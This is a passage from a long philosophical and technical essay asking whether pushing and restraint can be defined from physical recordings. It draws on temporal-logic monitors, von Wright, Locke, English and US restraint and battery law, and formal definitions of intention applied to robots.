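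This method also explains why the momentum calculation goes wrong. If we hold the 60 Ns from the stranger's feet fixed and remove the 10 Ns from the hands, the stranger still reaches 0.86 metres per second, so the hands seem to make little difference. But if the stranger's feet moved because of the nudge, removing the nudge should remove the 60 Ns as well. Under Halpern's definition, we can hold facts fixed but don't have to, so here the nudge counts as a cause of the walking. If the stranger was leaving anyway, the nudge doesn't count, whether or not we hold the feet's contribution fixed. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know how the feet respond to the hands.

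### What causation monitoring in STL does

The "causation" monitors of Zhang and colleagues look like a possible solution because they work directly on a recording and an STL formula. One monitor collects the pairs of a signal predicate and a moment that determine whether the recording satisfies the formula. If a recording violates "$\varphi$ and $\psi$", the monitor collects the pairs responsible for whichever part fails. If it violates "always $\varphi$", the monitor collects them from every moment at which $\varphi$ fails. In their example of a car that must stay below a speed of 10, the monitor finds two violations, from time 20 to 35 and from 40 to 45. A second monitor measures how far each reading is from affecting that result.

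In the shove whose robustness was calculated earlier, the readings that make the push formula true are the forces from 0.1 to 0.6 seconds and the distances from 1.1 to 1.4 seconds. These readings would help someone check why software reported a push. But the monitor would select the same readings for both of the robots above, because it uses only the formula and the recording.

### Can a simulator supply the missing run?

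For a passive body, a physics model can usually estimate what would have happened without the contact. If a 70 kg dummy on wheels rolls forward after a push, a simulation with the contact force set to zero shows whether it would have moved anyway, for example because the floor slopes. The result depends on how accurate the model's values for mass, friction and slope are, but engineers can measure these in advance.

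The body doesn't have to be passive, as long as its reactions can be reproduced. Yaacov and colleagues study simulated cars steered by a neural network. When a car crashes, they rerun the simulation with obstacles moved or removed to find out which ones led to the crash. They don't need to understand the network, because they can run it again. The same approach would tell the two robots apart. It relies on their assumption that only the surroundings vary, so the same scene and starting state always produce the same run.

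A person can't be run again, so a model has to stand in for them. The simplest one treats a standing person as an inverted pendulum and adjusts the position $x$ of the centre of mass for its speed $v$:

$$\xi = x + \frac{v}{\sqrt{g/l}}$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $l$ is the length of the pendulum. The person can keep their balance without stepping as long as $\xi$ stays behind the toes. Suppose $l$ is 1 metre and the centre of mass starts 12 cm behind the toes. A quick push of 10 Ns on a 70 kg person moves $\xi$ forward by less than 5 cm, so they don't have to step. In this model, they have to step once the push reaches about 26 Ns.

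The average threshold of about 15 Ns is far lower than that. Emmens and colleagues explain that pendulum models predict when people must step, but people often step when they could have kept their feet in place. Their neural network predicted steps better than these models, but it was trained only on people's responses to pushes, so it can't predict whether someone on a platform would have walked off without being pushed.

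Even a person's own earlier responses don't reliably predict whether a push will make them step. Emmens and colleagues first estimated the push strength at which each participant would step, then applied pushes ranging from slightly below that threshold to well above it. They analysed 580 responses, of which 182 were steps. Given the number of pushes at each strength, at least 148 of the pushes that produced no step must have been stronger than the participant's estimated threshold. The first estimate was coarse, and participants may have become better at absorbing pushes.

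Participants in push experiments also differ from people on a platform. Those Feldmann and colleagues studied had come to stand in rows of 20, so a model of the experiment can reasonably assume that they would have stayed where they were without a push. People on a platform often walk off for their own reasons, so a model could at best estimate how likely they were to have stayed without a push. Anyone who used that estimate to decide whether a push moved them would have to choose how high the likelihood must be.

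## Can restraint be defined when nothing moves?

Restraint is the hardest of the three act types to define physically because, unlike a successful push, successful restraint leaves no displacement in the recording. To identify it, we have to judge whether the person would have left, or could have left, without the hold. Similarly, to say that a push moved someone, we have to judge whether they would have stayed put without it.

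The obvious attempt is to require contact force without movement. Let $F$ be the force with which the arms press on the person, and let $d$ be the distance moved over the last second, as in the push formula. With illustrative thresholds:

$$\Diamond_{[0,10]}\,\Box_{[0,5]}\big(F \ge 30\;\wedge\;|d| \le 0.05\big)$$

Restraint could be defined as the arms pressing on a person with at least 30 N for five seconds while the person never moves more than 5 cm in a second. The man who leaned on someone in the earlier test cases meets this definition, and so does a long hug.

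### Four people within someone's arms

In these invented cases, a person stands still for five seconds with somebody's arms around them.

| Case | Force from the arms | Movement | If the person tried to walk off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guard grips the person | 60 N | none | the arms tighten and the person stays |
| A friend hugs the person | 60 N | none | the arms open and the person leaves |
| A guard's arms form a loose ring | 0 N | none | the arms close and the person stays |
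| A friend's arms form a loose ring | 0 N | none | the arms open and the person leaves |

Contact force separates the grip and the hug from the two loose rings. But restraint depends on the last column, which the recording does not capture. By the identical-recordings test, no formula over these signals can distinguish the grip from the hug, or one ring from the other.

If the person tried to walk off, a longer recording would show whether they were restrained. But many people never try, because they are content, afraid, or can see that it would be useless. It is also unclear whether the guard's loose ring restrains someone who hasn't tested it.

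### Keeping things as they are

Von Wright has a place for acts that change nothing. In *Act and Ability* he calls it "preserving" when someone keeps a state going that would otherwise end, and "suppressing" when someone keeps a state from arising that otherwise would. If $p$ means "the person has walked away", restraining them is suppressing $p$. In the three-part notation that Lucas used for bringing something about, this would be:

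$$\mathrm{Ac}(\neg p,\; \neg p,\; p)$$

When a push moves someone, the recording shows a difference between before and after that the push might explain. When a guard restrains someone who stays still, there is no such difference, so we can tell that the guard achieved anything only if we know what would have happened without the restraint.

This analysis has an awkward result. If the person had no plans to leave, the guard's grip suppresses nothing, however tight it is.

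Von Wright's account of hindering avoids this. To hinder someone is to make it impossible for them to do something on a particular occasion that they are generally able to do. Someone who can walk but is held by the guard can't leave, whether or not they want to. A person who can't walk at all has no such ability for the guard to interfere with. Von Wright also separates hindering from disabling, which takes away the ability itself, as an injury might.

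The guard's grip hinders the content person because they could otherwise have moved, but it suppresses nothing because they would have stayed still anyway. A physical definition of restraint would have to choose between hindering and suppressing, and neither describes what happened in the recording, since both depend on what the person could or would have done without the grip.

### The man who stays willingly

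The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, in *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, describes a case of restraint in which no arms hold the person. Some people carry a sleeping man into a room and lock him in. He wakes to find someone he has longed to see, and he gladly stays. Locke says that the man stays voluntarily but isn't at liberty, because he couldn't leave if he chose to.

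Samuel Rickless explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* (2026) that freedom, for Locke, is the power to do a thing if one wills to do it, together with the power not to do it if one wills not to. The man in the room has the power to stay if he wills to stay, but he lacks the power to leave if he wills to leave. Since he never wills to leave, lacking that power doesn't affect anything he does.

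Nobody touches the man, and he doesn't touch the locked door, so every contact force and movement could be the same if it were unlocked. Adding the bolt's position to the recorded forces and movements would distinguish these two cases, but a bolt doesn't confine someone who has the key. Care England's *Care Planning Tool* for care homes treats a locked front door as restraint only for a resident who doesn't have access to the code or key. If residents have to remember the code, the same door can restrain a resident who forgets it but not one who remembers it.

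Whether the locked-in man counts as restrained depends on the definition. Locke uses "restraint" only for hindering or stopping an action "contrary to his volition", so for Locke the man isn't restrained until he wants to leave. Von Wright's concept of hindering applies to him even before then.

Commentators also disagree about what keeps the man in the room. Some doubt that his wish to stay can be the cause, because the lock would have kept him there anyway. Rickless points to the view that such cases have two causes, so both the wish and the lock can keep him there. Von Wright took a similar view of the two people who shoot at once.

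### What the law requires

Hospital staff and police have to apply legal definitions, so these definitions can help show whether the difficulties are only philosophical. In England and Wales, section 6(4) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* defines restraint for the care of people who can't make a decision for themselves. Under this definition, a carer restrains a person by using or threatening force to get something done that the person resists, or by restricting the person's liberty of movement, whether or not the person resists.

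The law's most physical definition is the one based on force, but even a threat of force can meet it, and the person must be resisting. The definition based on liberty requires no force. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* give three examples of restraint: pulling someone away from the road, putting a seat belt on them in a car, and sedating them for treatment. Pulling someone away from the road involves a lot of force and movement. A seat belt may press on a passenger with only a few newtons until the car brakes or the passenger leans forward.

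The US federal rule for hospitals, 42 CFR 482.13(e) (eCFR, *Condition of participation*), defines restraint as any manual method, device, material or equipment that immobilises a patient or reduces their ability to move their arms, legs, body or head freely. This definition is based on the patient's ability to move and doesn't mention resistance. A drug also counts if staff use it to manage the patient's behaviour or restrict their movement and it isn't a standard treatment or dosage for the patient's condition.

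Its exceptions depend on purpose. Holding a patient for a routine physical examination doesn't count as restraint, and neither does a method that protects them from falling out of bed. Suppose a nurse holds a patient's forearm still with 40 N for ten seconds, once to examine it and once to stop the patient from reaching for a door handle. The forces and positions can be identical, but the exception covers only the examination.

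The rule defines seclusion separately as the involuntary confinement of a patient alone in a room that they are physically prevented from leaving. Locke's man would not be secluded, because he has company and wants to stay. If he were a person in care under the English Act, locking him in would count as restraint.

Older English law distinguished between confining someone and merely getting in their way. In *Bird v Jones* (1845), a bridge company had fenced off part of the footway on Hammersmith Bridge for people watching a regatta. Bird climbed over the fence, and two policemen stopped him from going further. They would have let him go back, but he refused and stood there for about half an hour. Three of the four Queen's Bench judges held that this was not imprisonment. One of them, Patteson, described imprisonment as "a total restraint of the liberty of the person", not a partial obstruction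 of his will.

Another judge, Coleridge, gave an example that works as an identical-recordings test. If somebody walls up both ends of a street overnight and the houses have no other way out, the residents are prisoners. If only one end is walled up, they aren't, even if armed men guard the wall. A recording of a resident asleep in bed would be the same in both cases.

Lord Denman, who dissented, asked why it should matter that Bird could go somewhere else. He argued that a man locked in a room is still imprisoned even if he could escape through a window. He and Patteson still agreed that imprisonment doesn't require touching. Williams, another judge in the majority, gave the example of a person who walks along with a constable because he understands that he has no choice. More recently, the UK Supreme Court upheld damages for a man under an unlawful immigration curfew. Temple Garden Chambers'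 *Jalloh, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2020) reports that the court said a threat of legal process can be enough to keep someone in place.

The table separates the elements of these definitions.

| Definition | Physical element | Ability | Resistance | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, force | force, or only a threat of it | not mentioned | required | to get the resisted act done |
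| *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, liberty | none specified | liberty of movement is restricted | irrelevant | not in the definition, but the limits cover acts "intended to restrain" |
| eCFR, restraint other than by drugs | a manual method, device, material or equipment | reduced | not mentioned | decides several exceptions |
| Queen's Bench, imprisonment | a boundary, which need not be visible | no way out | staying against one's will, in Patteson's account | not mentioned by the majority |

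None of the four specifies an amount of force, a duration or a distance.

### Restraint that nobody has tested

English courts have also considered a case much like the guard's loose ring. L, an autistic man who could not speak, lived on an unlocked hospital ward in 1997 and never tried to leave. His psychiatrist said she would have detained him formally if he had resisted admission. The Court of Appeal held that a person is detained if those in control of the premises intend not to let them leave and are able to stop them.

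On appeal, the House of Lords rejected this test in *In re L (by his next friend GE)* (1998). Lord Goff held that imprisonment requires an actual restraint, and that a restraint conditional on somebody's trying to leave isn't enough. Yet he accepted that posting a policeman outside a door to keep a man in does imprison the man, even though the policeman would act only if the man came out. The clearest difference is that the policeman is already in position. A camera could record that, but it could record a policeman in the same position if he were there to keep intruders out.

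Lord Nolan agreed that the hospital had acted lawfully but thought it had detained L, because staff watched him closely and would not have let him go. The European Court of Human Rights later held that the hospital had deprived L of his liberty.

The courts still disagree about how much a person's own attitude matters. The UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) overruled the court's 2014 decision that a person's lack of objection was irrelevant to whether they were confined. The judgment concerns deprivation of liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires more than restricted movement. The court now treats objections as relevant, partly because overriding them tends to lead to conflict and physical force. If someone can express a view and is happy where they live, it will usually be hard to say that anyone is coercing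 them.

The court also discussed a 12-year-old girl with profound disabilities who could neither leave her placement nor form the wish to leave. It held that nobody was preventing her from leaving. This is von Wright's condition that a person can be hindered only from doing something they are otherwise able to do.

### Defining restraint by a capacity to resist

A defender of the physical view can reply that the guard's arms and the locked door have something measurable in common, namely that they would resist an attempt to leave. How much resistance is needed can be calculated. A 70 kg person who starts from rest can push forward only as hard as the friction under their feet allows. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, which is plausible for shoes on a dry floor, the limit is:

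$$0.6 \times 70 \times 9.81 \approx 410 \text{ N}$$

Arms that can supply 410 N can hold this person in place, however hard the person tries to walk away. On ice, with a friction coefficient of 0.05, about 34 N would be enough. The threshold therefore depends on the person and the floor as well as the arms.

Strength isn't sufficient, though, because the friend's arms may be as strong as the guard's. The definition has to require that the arms *would* resist. Let $S$ be the set of recordings that are possible with the arms in place, and $S_0$ the set that are possible without them:

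$$\forall w' \in S:\; w' \models \text{tries} \Rightarrow w' \not\models \text{leaves} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists\, w'' \in S_0:\; w'' \models \text{leaves}$$

A person is restrained if every attempt to leave fails with the arms in place, and the person leaves in at least one possible recording without them. The second condition excludes people who couldn't leave anyway. This definition gives the right answer for all four people in the table, and for Locke's man if we replace the arms with the lock. But, like causation, it depends on possible recordings. A recording in which the person stands still meets the first condition trivially, because it contains no attempt to leave, and it doesn't show whether the second is met.

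Predicting how a restraint would respond is a minor problem for locks, straps and seat belts. An engineer can pull on a strap with 410 N and expect it to respond the same way tomorrow. A guard's response depends on a decision he may not have made yet, so measuring the strength of his arms won't show what he would do. For this kind of situation, the Court of Appeal's test in L's case required an intention to prevent the person from leaving as well as the ability to do so.

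### Defining restraint by opposed movement

The defender can instead give up on untested restraint and count only force that opposes an attempt to move. Let $v$ be the person's speed in the direction they set off, and $F_b$ the force from the arms in the opposite direction:

$$\Diamond_{[0,10]}\Big(v \ge 0.2\;\wedge\;\Diamond_{[0,0.5]}\,\Box_{[0,1]}\big(F_b \ge 30\;\wedge\;|v| \le 0.05\big)\Big)$$

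One condition for restraint is that the person sets off at 0.2 metres per second or faster, the arms almost stop them within half a second, and the arms keep pressing back with at least 30 N for a full second. This can be checked on a single recording. It includes someone who lunges forward in the guard's grip and excludes the hug in the table.

The formula also counts it as restraint when someone catches a falling person and holds them for a second before standing them up, because the hands stop a moving body. But the falling person wasn't trying to move that way. Locke says that a man who falls when a bridge breaks under him would prefer not to fall, so stopping the fall would not hinder him contrary to his volition. The formula misses the most effective restraint, in which the guard grips someone so tightly that they never reach 0.2 metres per second.

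To include the tight grip, the definition needs a measure of attempted movement. A force plate under the feet can record effort, but it can't distinguish trying to move from trying to stay. If the person strains forward with 150 N against the floor and the guard's arms hold them back with 150 N, nothing moves. The forces are the same, and again nothing moves, if the guard tries to drag the person backward with 150 N and the person braces with 150 N at the feet to stay in place.

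In both cases the forces at the hands and feet are the same. If the posture is the same too, so are the joint torques, because for a body at rest they follow from the posture and the outside forces. The timing need not differ either, because as long as the body stays completely still, the two horizontal forces balance at every moment and neither rises before the other. Real bodies move slightly, and a sensitive motion-capture suit might pick up a small forward or backward shift at the start. That shift could make a good detector, but breathing or swaying can also cause a small shift forward.

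Sedation is also a problem for this definition. A sedated patient may not try to move, so there is nothing for a force to oppose, yet sedation for treatment counts as restraint under the notes to the English Act. Under the 2026 judgment, a person's compliance likewise carries little weight if medication may have suppressed their objections.

What someone says is often the best evidence of what they are trying to do. Bird had told the policemen which way he wanted to go, and for most of the next half hour he just stood on the bridge.

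## Must a push be done by an agent, or on purpose?

Knowing what Bird was trying to do helped to decide whether the policemen restrained him, but the harder questions about a push concern whoever or whatever does the pushing. Three claims about this are easy to confuse. The weakest is that a push needs something that pushes. A stronger claim is that the push must be something an agent does, so a man thrown against a stranger by a crowd hasn't pushed anybody. The strongest is that the agent must intend to push.

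### Can the wind push someone?

"The wind pushed him into the road" is ordinary English, and the physics supports it. For air of density $\rho$ moving at speed $v$ against a body with frontal area $A$ and drag coefficient $C$, the force is:

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, v^2 C A = 0.5 \times 1.2 \times 20^2 \times 1 \times 0.7 \approx 170 \text{ N}$$

A gale of 20 metres per second presses on a standing adult with more force than the average Jülich push of about 110 N. If the person moves 10 cm within a second, the gale meets both conditions of the original push formula.

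The philosophers Alvarez and Hyman (1998) argue in *Agents and their Actions* that inanimate things can be agents in the full sense. On their account, to act is to exercise a power to cause an event, so the sun acts when it bleaches a curtain. Like Steward, they treat agents as causes, but they stress that an agent causes the result of an action, not the action itself.

Alvarez and Hyman reply to Richard Taylor, who held that only things that move themselves can be agents. Taylor pointed out that it is never up to acid whether it dissolves zinc. Alvarez and Hyman accept this, but conclude only that the acid can't choose whether to use its power. They also reject the idea that inanimate things are always passive. A boxer is active when he lands a punch and passive when he receives one, so whether something is active or passive depends on the particular action, not on what kind of thing it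 is.

Hyman's *Three Fallacies about Action* offers an argument against treating "the wind pushed him" as a figure of speech. If "bend" included the idea of intention, it would mean something different when the wind bends a branch than when a blacksmith bends a bar, but it means the same in both. We usually assume that a person who builds a shed knows what they are doing, but that assumption needn't be part of what "builds" means. We also assume that the Pope is wearing clothes when we hear that he walked across St Peter's Square, though "walked" doesn't mean "walked in clothes".

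Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, has a narrower view of agency. He allows that a ball can break a window, but takes this to mean that the ball's motion caused the breakage. By the same reasoning, the wind pushes someone only in the sense that moving air causes them to move. The dispute is about what counts as an agent, and "the wind pushed him" is true either way. The claim that every push has an agent is therefore false if only people and animals are agents, and excludes very little if the wind is one too.

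The word "push" doesn't itself require a person, which supports a physical definition. If a door slams into someone, a sensor on its far side can correctly register a push whether a man or a gust moved the door. A report that a person did the pushing would be mistaken if it was the wind.

### When is a push someone's own act?

Davidson's essay "Agency", first published in 1971 and reprinted in the same book, describes three ways a man may spill his coffee. He may spill it intentionally, he may intentionally empty his cup believing that it contains tea, or somebody may jiggle his hand. Davidson counts the spilling as the man's action in the first two cases but not in the third.

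The difference is that the man who thinks his coffee is tea still does something intentionally, which is to empty his cup. Emptying the cup and spilling the coffee are the same event under two descriptions, and it is intentional only under the first. Davidson therefore proposes that a person is the agent of an event if what they do is intentional under some description. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain and doesn't intentionally kill Polonius, but the man is Polonius, so killing Polonius is something Hamlet does.

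Suppose a man in a shop reaches for a jar and his elbow drives the woman beside him a step to the left. He didn't know she was there, but he reached for the jar intentionally. On Davidson's view, that same movement was also a shove, so the shove was his act. If the shop were on a ship and a wave threw him against her, the shove would not be his act. In a similar example from Davidson, a naval officer sinks a ship by pressing the wrong button. The officer is the agent if he pressed it to order tea, but not if a wave made him fall against it.

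The sentence "he pushed her" doesn't settle which kind of case it describes. Davidson notes that a man who spills his coffee because somebody jiggled his hand can still correctly say "I spilled the coffee". Similarly, "he pushed her" might be true of the man the wave threw, although the push wasn't his act.

Alvarez and Hyman deny that these are two descriptions of one event. They hold that two actions are the same only if they have the same result. If Jessica opens a trap by pulling a lever, the lever's movement and the trap's opening are different events, so pulling the lever and opening the trap are different actions. In the shop, then, the man's moving his elbow and his moving the woman are two actions, and he didn't intend the second under any description. They still count it as something he did, because he caused her to move and they don't think action has to be intentional. So on both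 accounts, the accidental shove is his act. The accounts can disagree when a person does nothing intentionally.

#### Sleep, reflexes and seizures

Hyman counts pulling the blanket across himself while asleep as an action of his, though not a voluntary one. On this view, a man who shoves his wife out of bed in his sleep has pushed her, and she would probably describe it that way. Davidson's test gives the opposite answer unless the sleeper's movement is intentional under some description, and it doesn't seem to be.

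Reflexes and seizures are harder for Alvarez and Hyman. They say that if a man's eyelids flutter because he has a tic, he doesn't flutter them. They can't explain this by his lack of intention, because they think the sun can act too. They would have to say that a part of his body caused the movement and he didn't. They distinguish what a person does from what the parts of the person's body do, and they doubt that people cause the events in their own brains that move their limbs. But they are unsure whether the person or a part of the body contracts the muscles, and suggest that the boundary may be vague. When a seizure drives a man's arm into a stranger, we can at least say that his arm pushed the stranger.

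The table applies these distinctions to a man and a stranger.

| Case | Does something push the stranger? | Is it the man's own act? | Does he intend to push the stranger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crowd throws the man against the stranger | yes | no | no |
| The man's arm hits the stranger during a seizure | yes | no | no |
| The man shoves the stranger in his sleep | yes | no for Davidson, yes for Hyman | no |
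| The man's elbow hits the stranger as he reaches for a jar | yes | yes | no |
| The man shoves the stranger on the platform | yes | yes | yes |
| The man presses the falling stranger upright | yes | yes | yes |

In the last row, the rescue, the man knows what he is doing and means to press on the stranger's back, so requiring an agent and an intention does not exclude this case. Excluding rescues would require another condition, such as one about the man's reason for pressing or the stranger's likely consent.

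The table leaves out the stumble because Davidson's test classifies it differently depending on why the man's hands move. If they fly up by reflex, the push isn't his act. If he puts them out to break his fall, the push is his act, because he makes that movement intentionally and the same movement pushes the stranger.

#### Tripping, and keeping still

Davidson's test may include too much. He says that tripping over a rug is not itself an action. But if he trips while intentionally walking to the dining room, an intentional movement of his caused him to trip, so he tripped himself, and that is an action. He also holds that an agent causes whatever his actions cause. Together, these claims imply that a man who catches his foot on a kerb and falls against a stranger has moved the stranger as an agent, while a man who falls because a wave tilts the deck has not. Yet the two men may fall in the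 same way and have equally little control over where they land.

A defender of the test can accept this result, because being the agent of an event isn't the same as being to blame for it. We would also naturally ask the man who tripped, but not the man on the ship, whether he was looking where he was going. The drawback is that agency then depends on how the fall began, perhaps several seconds before the contact.

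Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, argues that people can do things intentionally without any event that is their doing them. For example, someone irritated by a ringing telephone can intentionally let it ring without moving at all. Similarly, suppose a person is about to walk into someone's stationary arm, and the arm's owner sees them coming, could lower it, and deliberately leaves it where it is. The arm exerts a force on the walker, but most people would call this blocking the walker's way, not pushing. So even an intentional contribution to a forceful contact isn't sufficient for a push, and how the bodies move still matters.

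### Is "he pushed her by accident" a contradiction?

A push doesn't have to be intentional. "He pushed her by accident" isn't strange in the way that "he murdered her by accident" is. People apologise for accidental pushes every day, and listeners don't object that a push must be intentional.

Hyman compares "kill", "murder" and "assassinate". To kill is just to cause a death, whether or not the killer knows it, and he says he sometimes kills an ant by treading on it as he crosses the garden. "Murder" adds that the killing is wicked or unlawful. Davidson lists verbs for acts that can only be intentional, such as lying and cheating, and contrasts them with verbs like "spill" and "insult", which can describe acts done intentionally or not.

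"Attack", like "lie", implies purpose. A man can attack the wrong person by mistake, but he can't attack a stranger by accident. "Push", "bump" and "hit" are like "spill", because people can do these things accidentally. "Restrain" is less clear. A seat belt restrains a passenger without any intention, but legal definitions of restraint often depend on purpose.

Merriam-Webster defines pushing as pressing "in order to drive or impel", which seems to imply that a push must have a purpose. More plausibly, dictionaries describe the typical push, which does have one. "I pushed the wrong button by accident" and "she pushed the vase off the shelf with her elbow" need no correction, which makes it harder to defend the definition by calling "he pushed her by accident" loose talk for "he bumped into her".

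"By accident" can also refer to different things. The man may have mistaken the stranger for a friend he meant to push, or he may have meant only to reach for a jar. He intended to push someone in the first case but not in the second. Intending to push someone isn't always enough to make the push intentional, either. Suppose a man has decided to shove a stranger, but a moment before he does, a runner knocks him into the stranger's back. He intended to push the stranger and his hands did push him, but the intention didn't cause the push. Calling a push intentional is therefore partly a causal claim, which again raises the problem that a recording doesn't show what caused what.

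### What the law of battery requires

Courts have had to separate contact, agency and intention for four hundred years, because people who have injured somebody tend to deny one of the three. Battery is the legal wrong of applying unlawful force to another person. In an early battery case, *Weaver v Ward* (1616), two soldiers from the same company were taking part in a mock fight against another company when Ward's musket went off and injured Weaver. Ward pleaded that it happened by accident and against his will.

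Ward lost, because the court said that a defendant could escape liability only if he was "utterly without his fault". *Sullivan v. Murphy* (Pennsylvania Court of Common Pleas, 1839) records the court's example of such a case: "if a man by force take my hand and strike you". The owner of the hand isn't the agent of the blow. But Ward's own musket had injured Weaver, and his lack of intention didn't excuse him. The law of the time thus came close to Davidson's distinction, since it held people responsible for their own unintended acts but not for movements that somebody else forced on them. It differed from Davidson on mental illness, since a "lunatic" who hurt someone had to pay damages, according to the passage quoted in *Bullock v. Babcock*.

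In the Pennsylvania case, Murphy was drinking brandy in a Philadelphia tavern and stepped back to let some new arrivals reach the bar. He stumbled and fell against a stove that had several gallons of hot water on it, and the water scalded Sullivan. The judge told the jury that Murphy was liable if he fell because he had drunk too much, but not if the fall was an accident without any negligence. The fall and the flying water would have been the same in either case, so Murphy's liability depended on why he fell.

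Assault is a separate wrong, and in its older sense it requires no contact. In *Tuberville v Savage* (1669), a man put his hand on his sword and said that he would not put up with such language if the judges weren't in town. Since they were in town, his words meant that he wasn't going to attack, and the court found no assault. It held that the intention "as well as the act" makes an assault, so striking someone's arm during a conversation is not an assault, but aiming a blow and missing is. A force sensor on the other person would detect only the harmless strike. In *State v. Davis* (1840), an American judge likewise concluded that there is no assault without a present purpose to injure, whatever the appearances.

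#### What the defendant has to intend

Modern English courts have changed the rule so that someone injured by unintended contact has to sue for negligence. Battery requires an intentional act, but this doesn't settle what the person making the contact has to intend.

The main case is the Court of Appeal's *Wilson v. Pringle* (1986). One 13-year-old boy pulled at the bag that another was carrying over his shoulder, and the other boy fell and injured his hip. The first boy's lawyers argued that battery requires an intention to injure, but the court held that only the touching has to be intentional. It discussed an unreported 1975 case in which a boy had pushed another into a swimming pool. The trial judge held him liable because he meant to push, whether or not he meant to hurt anyone. A Canadian county court reached the same conclusion in *Bettel v. Yim* (1978). A shopkeeper grabbed and shook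 a boy who had thrown lit matches into his shop, and the shopkeeper's head struck the boy's nose. The shopkeeper had to pay for the injury, although he had intended the shaking and not the blow.

However, the court in *Wilson v. Pringle* added that the touching must be hostile, to exclude friendly contact such as the slaps on the back that a batsman gets after scoring a century. But it also said that hostility doesn't require ill will. Its example was a policewoman who took a woman's arm to stop her from walking away. The policewoman bore her no malice but had no legal right to detain her, and the court said that acting unlawfully made her action hostile. This makes the test nearly circular, because a court would have to know that a touch was unlawful before calling it hostile, and the test was meant to establish whether it was unlawful.

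In 1989 Lord Goff doubted that battery requires hostility, since a prank that gets out of hand or an over-friendly slap on the back can be unlawful without being hostile. The Court of Appeal has now agreed with him in *FXS v Mulberry Bush Organisation Limited* (2026), which concerned a care worker at a residential school who had three times held a child face down while he was trying to hit or bite her. She was protecting herself, but the school's policy prohibited the hold and nobody had trained her in it. According to Solicitors Journal's *FXS v Mulberry Bush Organisation* (2026), the court upheld the finding of battery and rejected the school's argument that battery requires hostile intent.

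Lord Goff had earlier offered a replacement for the hostility test in the case about the policewoman. Under his test, contact isn't battery if it is generally acceptable in daily life, like jostling in a busy station. This depends on what people in a particular place put up with, not on the contact alone or anyone's state of mind. An elbow in the ribs could be acceptable on a packed train but not on an empty one.

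In criminal law, recklessness can take the place of intention. In *Kevin Marland v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2023), the High Court upheld the conviction of a man who grabbed his drunken partner by the shoulders to take her to his car. He said he was worried about her safety on a dark road, but he knew that she didn't want him to hold her. The court also restated the rule that it must judge a defendant on the facts as he believed them to be. If he had honestly but wrongly thought that she agreed, he would not have been guilty, even if he had gripped her shoulders with the same force for the same time.

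The fullest statement of American law is the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which the American Law Institute published in 1965. For battery, it requires a harmful or offensive contact and an intent to cause such a contact or the fear of one. A person intends a result if they want it or are substantially certain that it will follow. The Restatement also requires an act, and its commentary excludes knee jerks, convulsions and movements during sleep, which is consistent with Davidson's view of the sleeper. American courts disagree about whether a defendant must intend only the contact or also the harm or offence.

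| Source | Contact | Mind |
|---|---|---|
| *Weaver v Ward* | a direct injury by the defendant's own act | no intention needed, but a faultless accident excuses |
| *Tuberville v Savage*, on assault | none needed | intention to assault |
| Court of Appeal, 1986 | any touching | intention to touch, and hostility |
| Court of Appeal, 2026 | any touching | no hostility needed |
| High Court, on the crime | any touching, however slight | intention or recklessness, judged on the facts as the defendant believed them |
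| Restatement | harmful or offensive | desire for the contact, or substantial certainty of it |

The physical part of battery is very easy to satisfy. A touch "however slight" can be lighter than the 3.5 N at which Paterna and colleagues began to count a push. Most of the argument in these cases is about the other elements. Battery now requires intention, but this does not show that pushing does. The courts were deciding when a person should pay or be punished, and they describe people as having pushed others before they decide that.

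### What would it mean for a robot to intend a push?

A rule that prohibits only intentional pushing needs an account of intention that applies to robots. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) give one in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They assume that the agent has probabilistic beliefs and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Under their definition, an agent acts in order to affect something if it would have had no reason to prefer that action if the thing were going to turn out the same way anyway.

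Suppose the agent does $a$, and let $o_a$ be the value that the outcome $O$ takes as a result. In simplified form, the agent intends to affect $O$ if some other action $a'$ satisfies:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid a',\; O = o_a]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[U]$ is the agent's expected utility, given its own beliefs. The right-hand side is the expected utility if the agent does something else but still gets the outcome $o_a$. If that would be at least as good as doing $a$, then $O$ was what made $a$ worth doing. $O$ must also belong to a minimal set of outcomes for which the inequality holds, so that irrelevant side effects don't count as intended.

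Suppose two robots are each trying to get a box from a shelf. Each can reach for it directly or swing its arm in a wide sweep. A person and a trolley are both near the direct path. One robot believes that the person is in the way and that the sweep will move them. The other believes that the trolley is in the way and that the sweep will go around it but hit the person. Each robot sweeps, pushes the person a step to the side, and gets the box. Each robot's utility rises by 10 for getting the box and falls by 1 for sweeping.

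| What the robot believes | Value of the sweep | Value of reaching directly | Value of reaching directly if the person moved anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is in the way | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| The trolley is in the way | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The robot that believes the person is in the way intends to move them, because it would reach directly for the box if they were going to move anyway. The other robot intends only to get the box. The arm movements, the forces and the person's step can be identical in both cases, so we can't determine which robot intended the push from any formula that uses only those signals.

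If someone asks the person to step aside first, the robot that thought the person was in the way reaches directly, while the other still sweeps. On this account, checking for intention, like checking for causation, therefore means comparing several possible runs. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a related definition for machine-learning systems in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is among its reasons for choosing as it did, so that it would have chosen differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. They use this definition to infer the intentions of trained agents and language models from how their behaviour changes.

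One objection is that these definitions excuse too much. Suppose the robot avoiding the trolley is 99 percent sure that its arm will hit the person. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, it still doesn't intend to hit them, because the contact doesn't help it get the box. Under the Restatement, substantial certainty would be enough for intent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can answer that they treat blame separately. Their measure of blameworthiness depends on how much less likely the outcome would have been if the agent had acted differently, and on what it would have had to give up to do so. So the robot can be to blame for a push it didn't intend, and a rule could cover pushes that a robot expects as well as those it intends.

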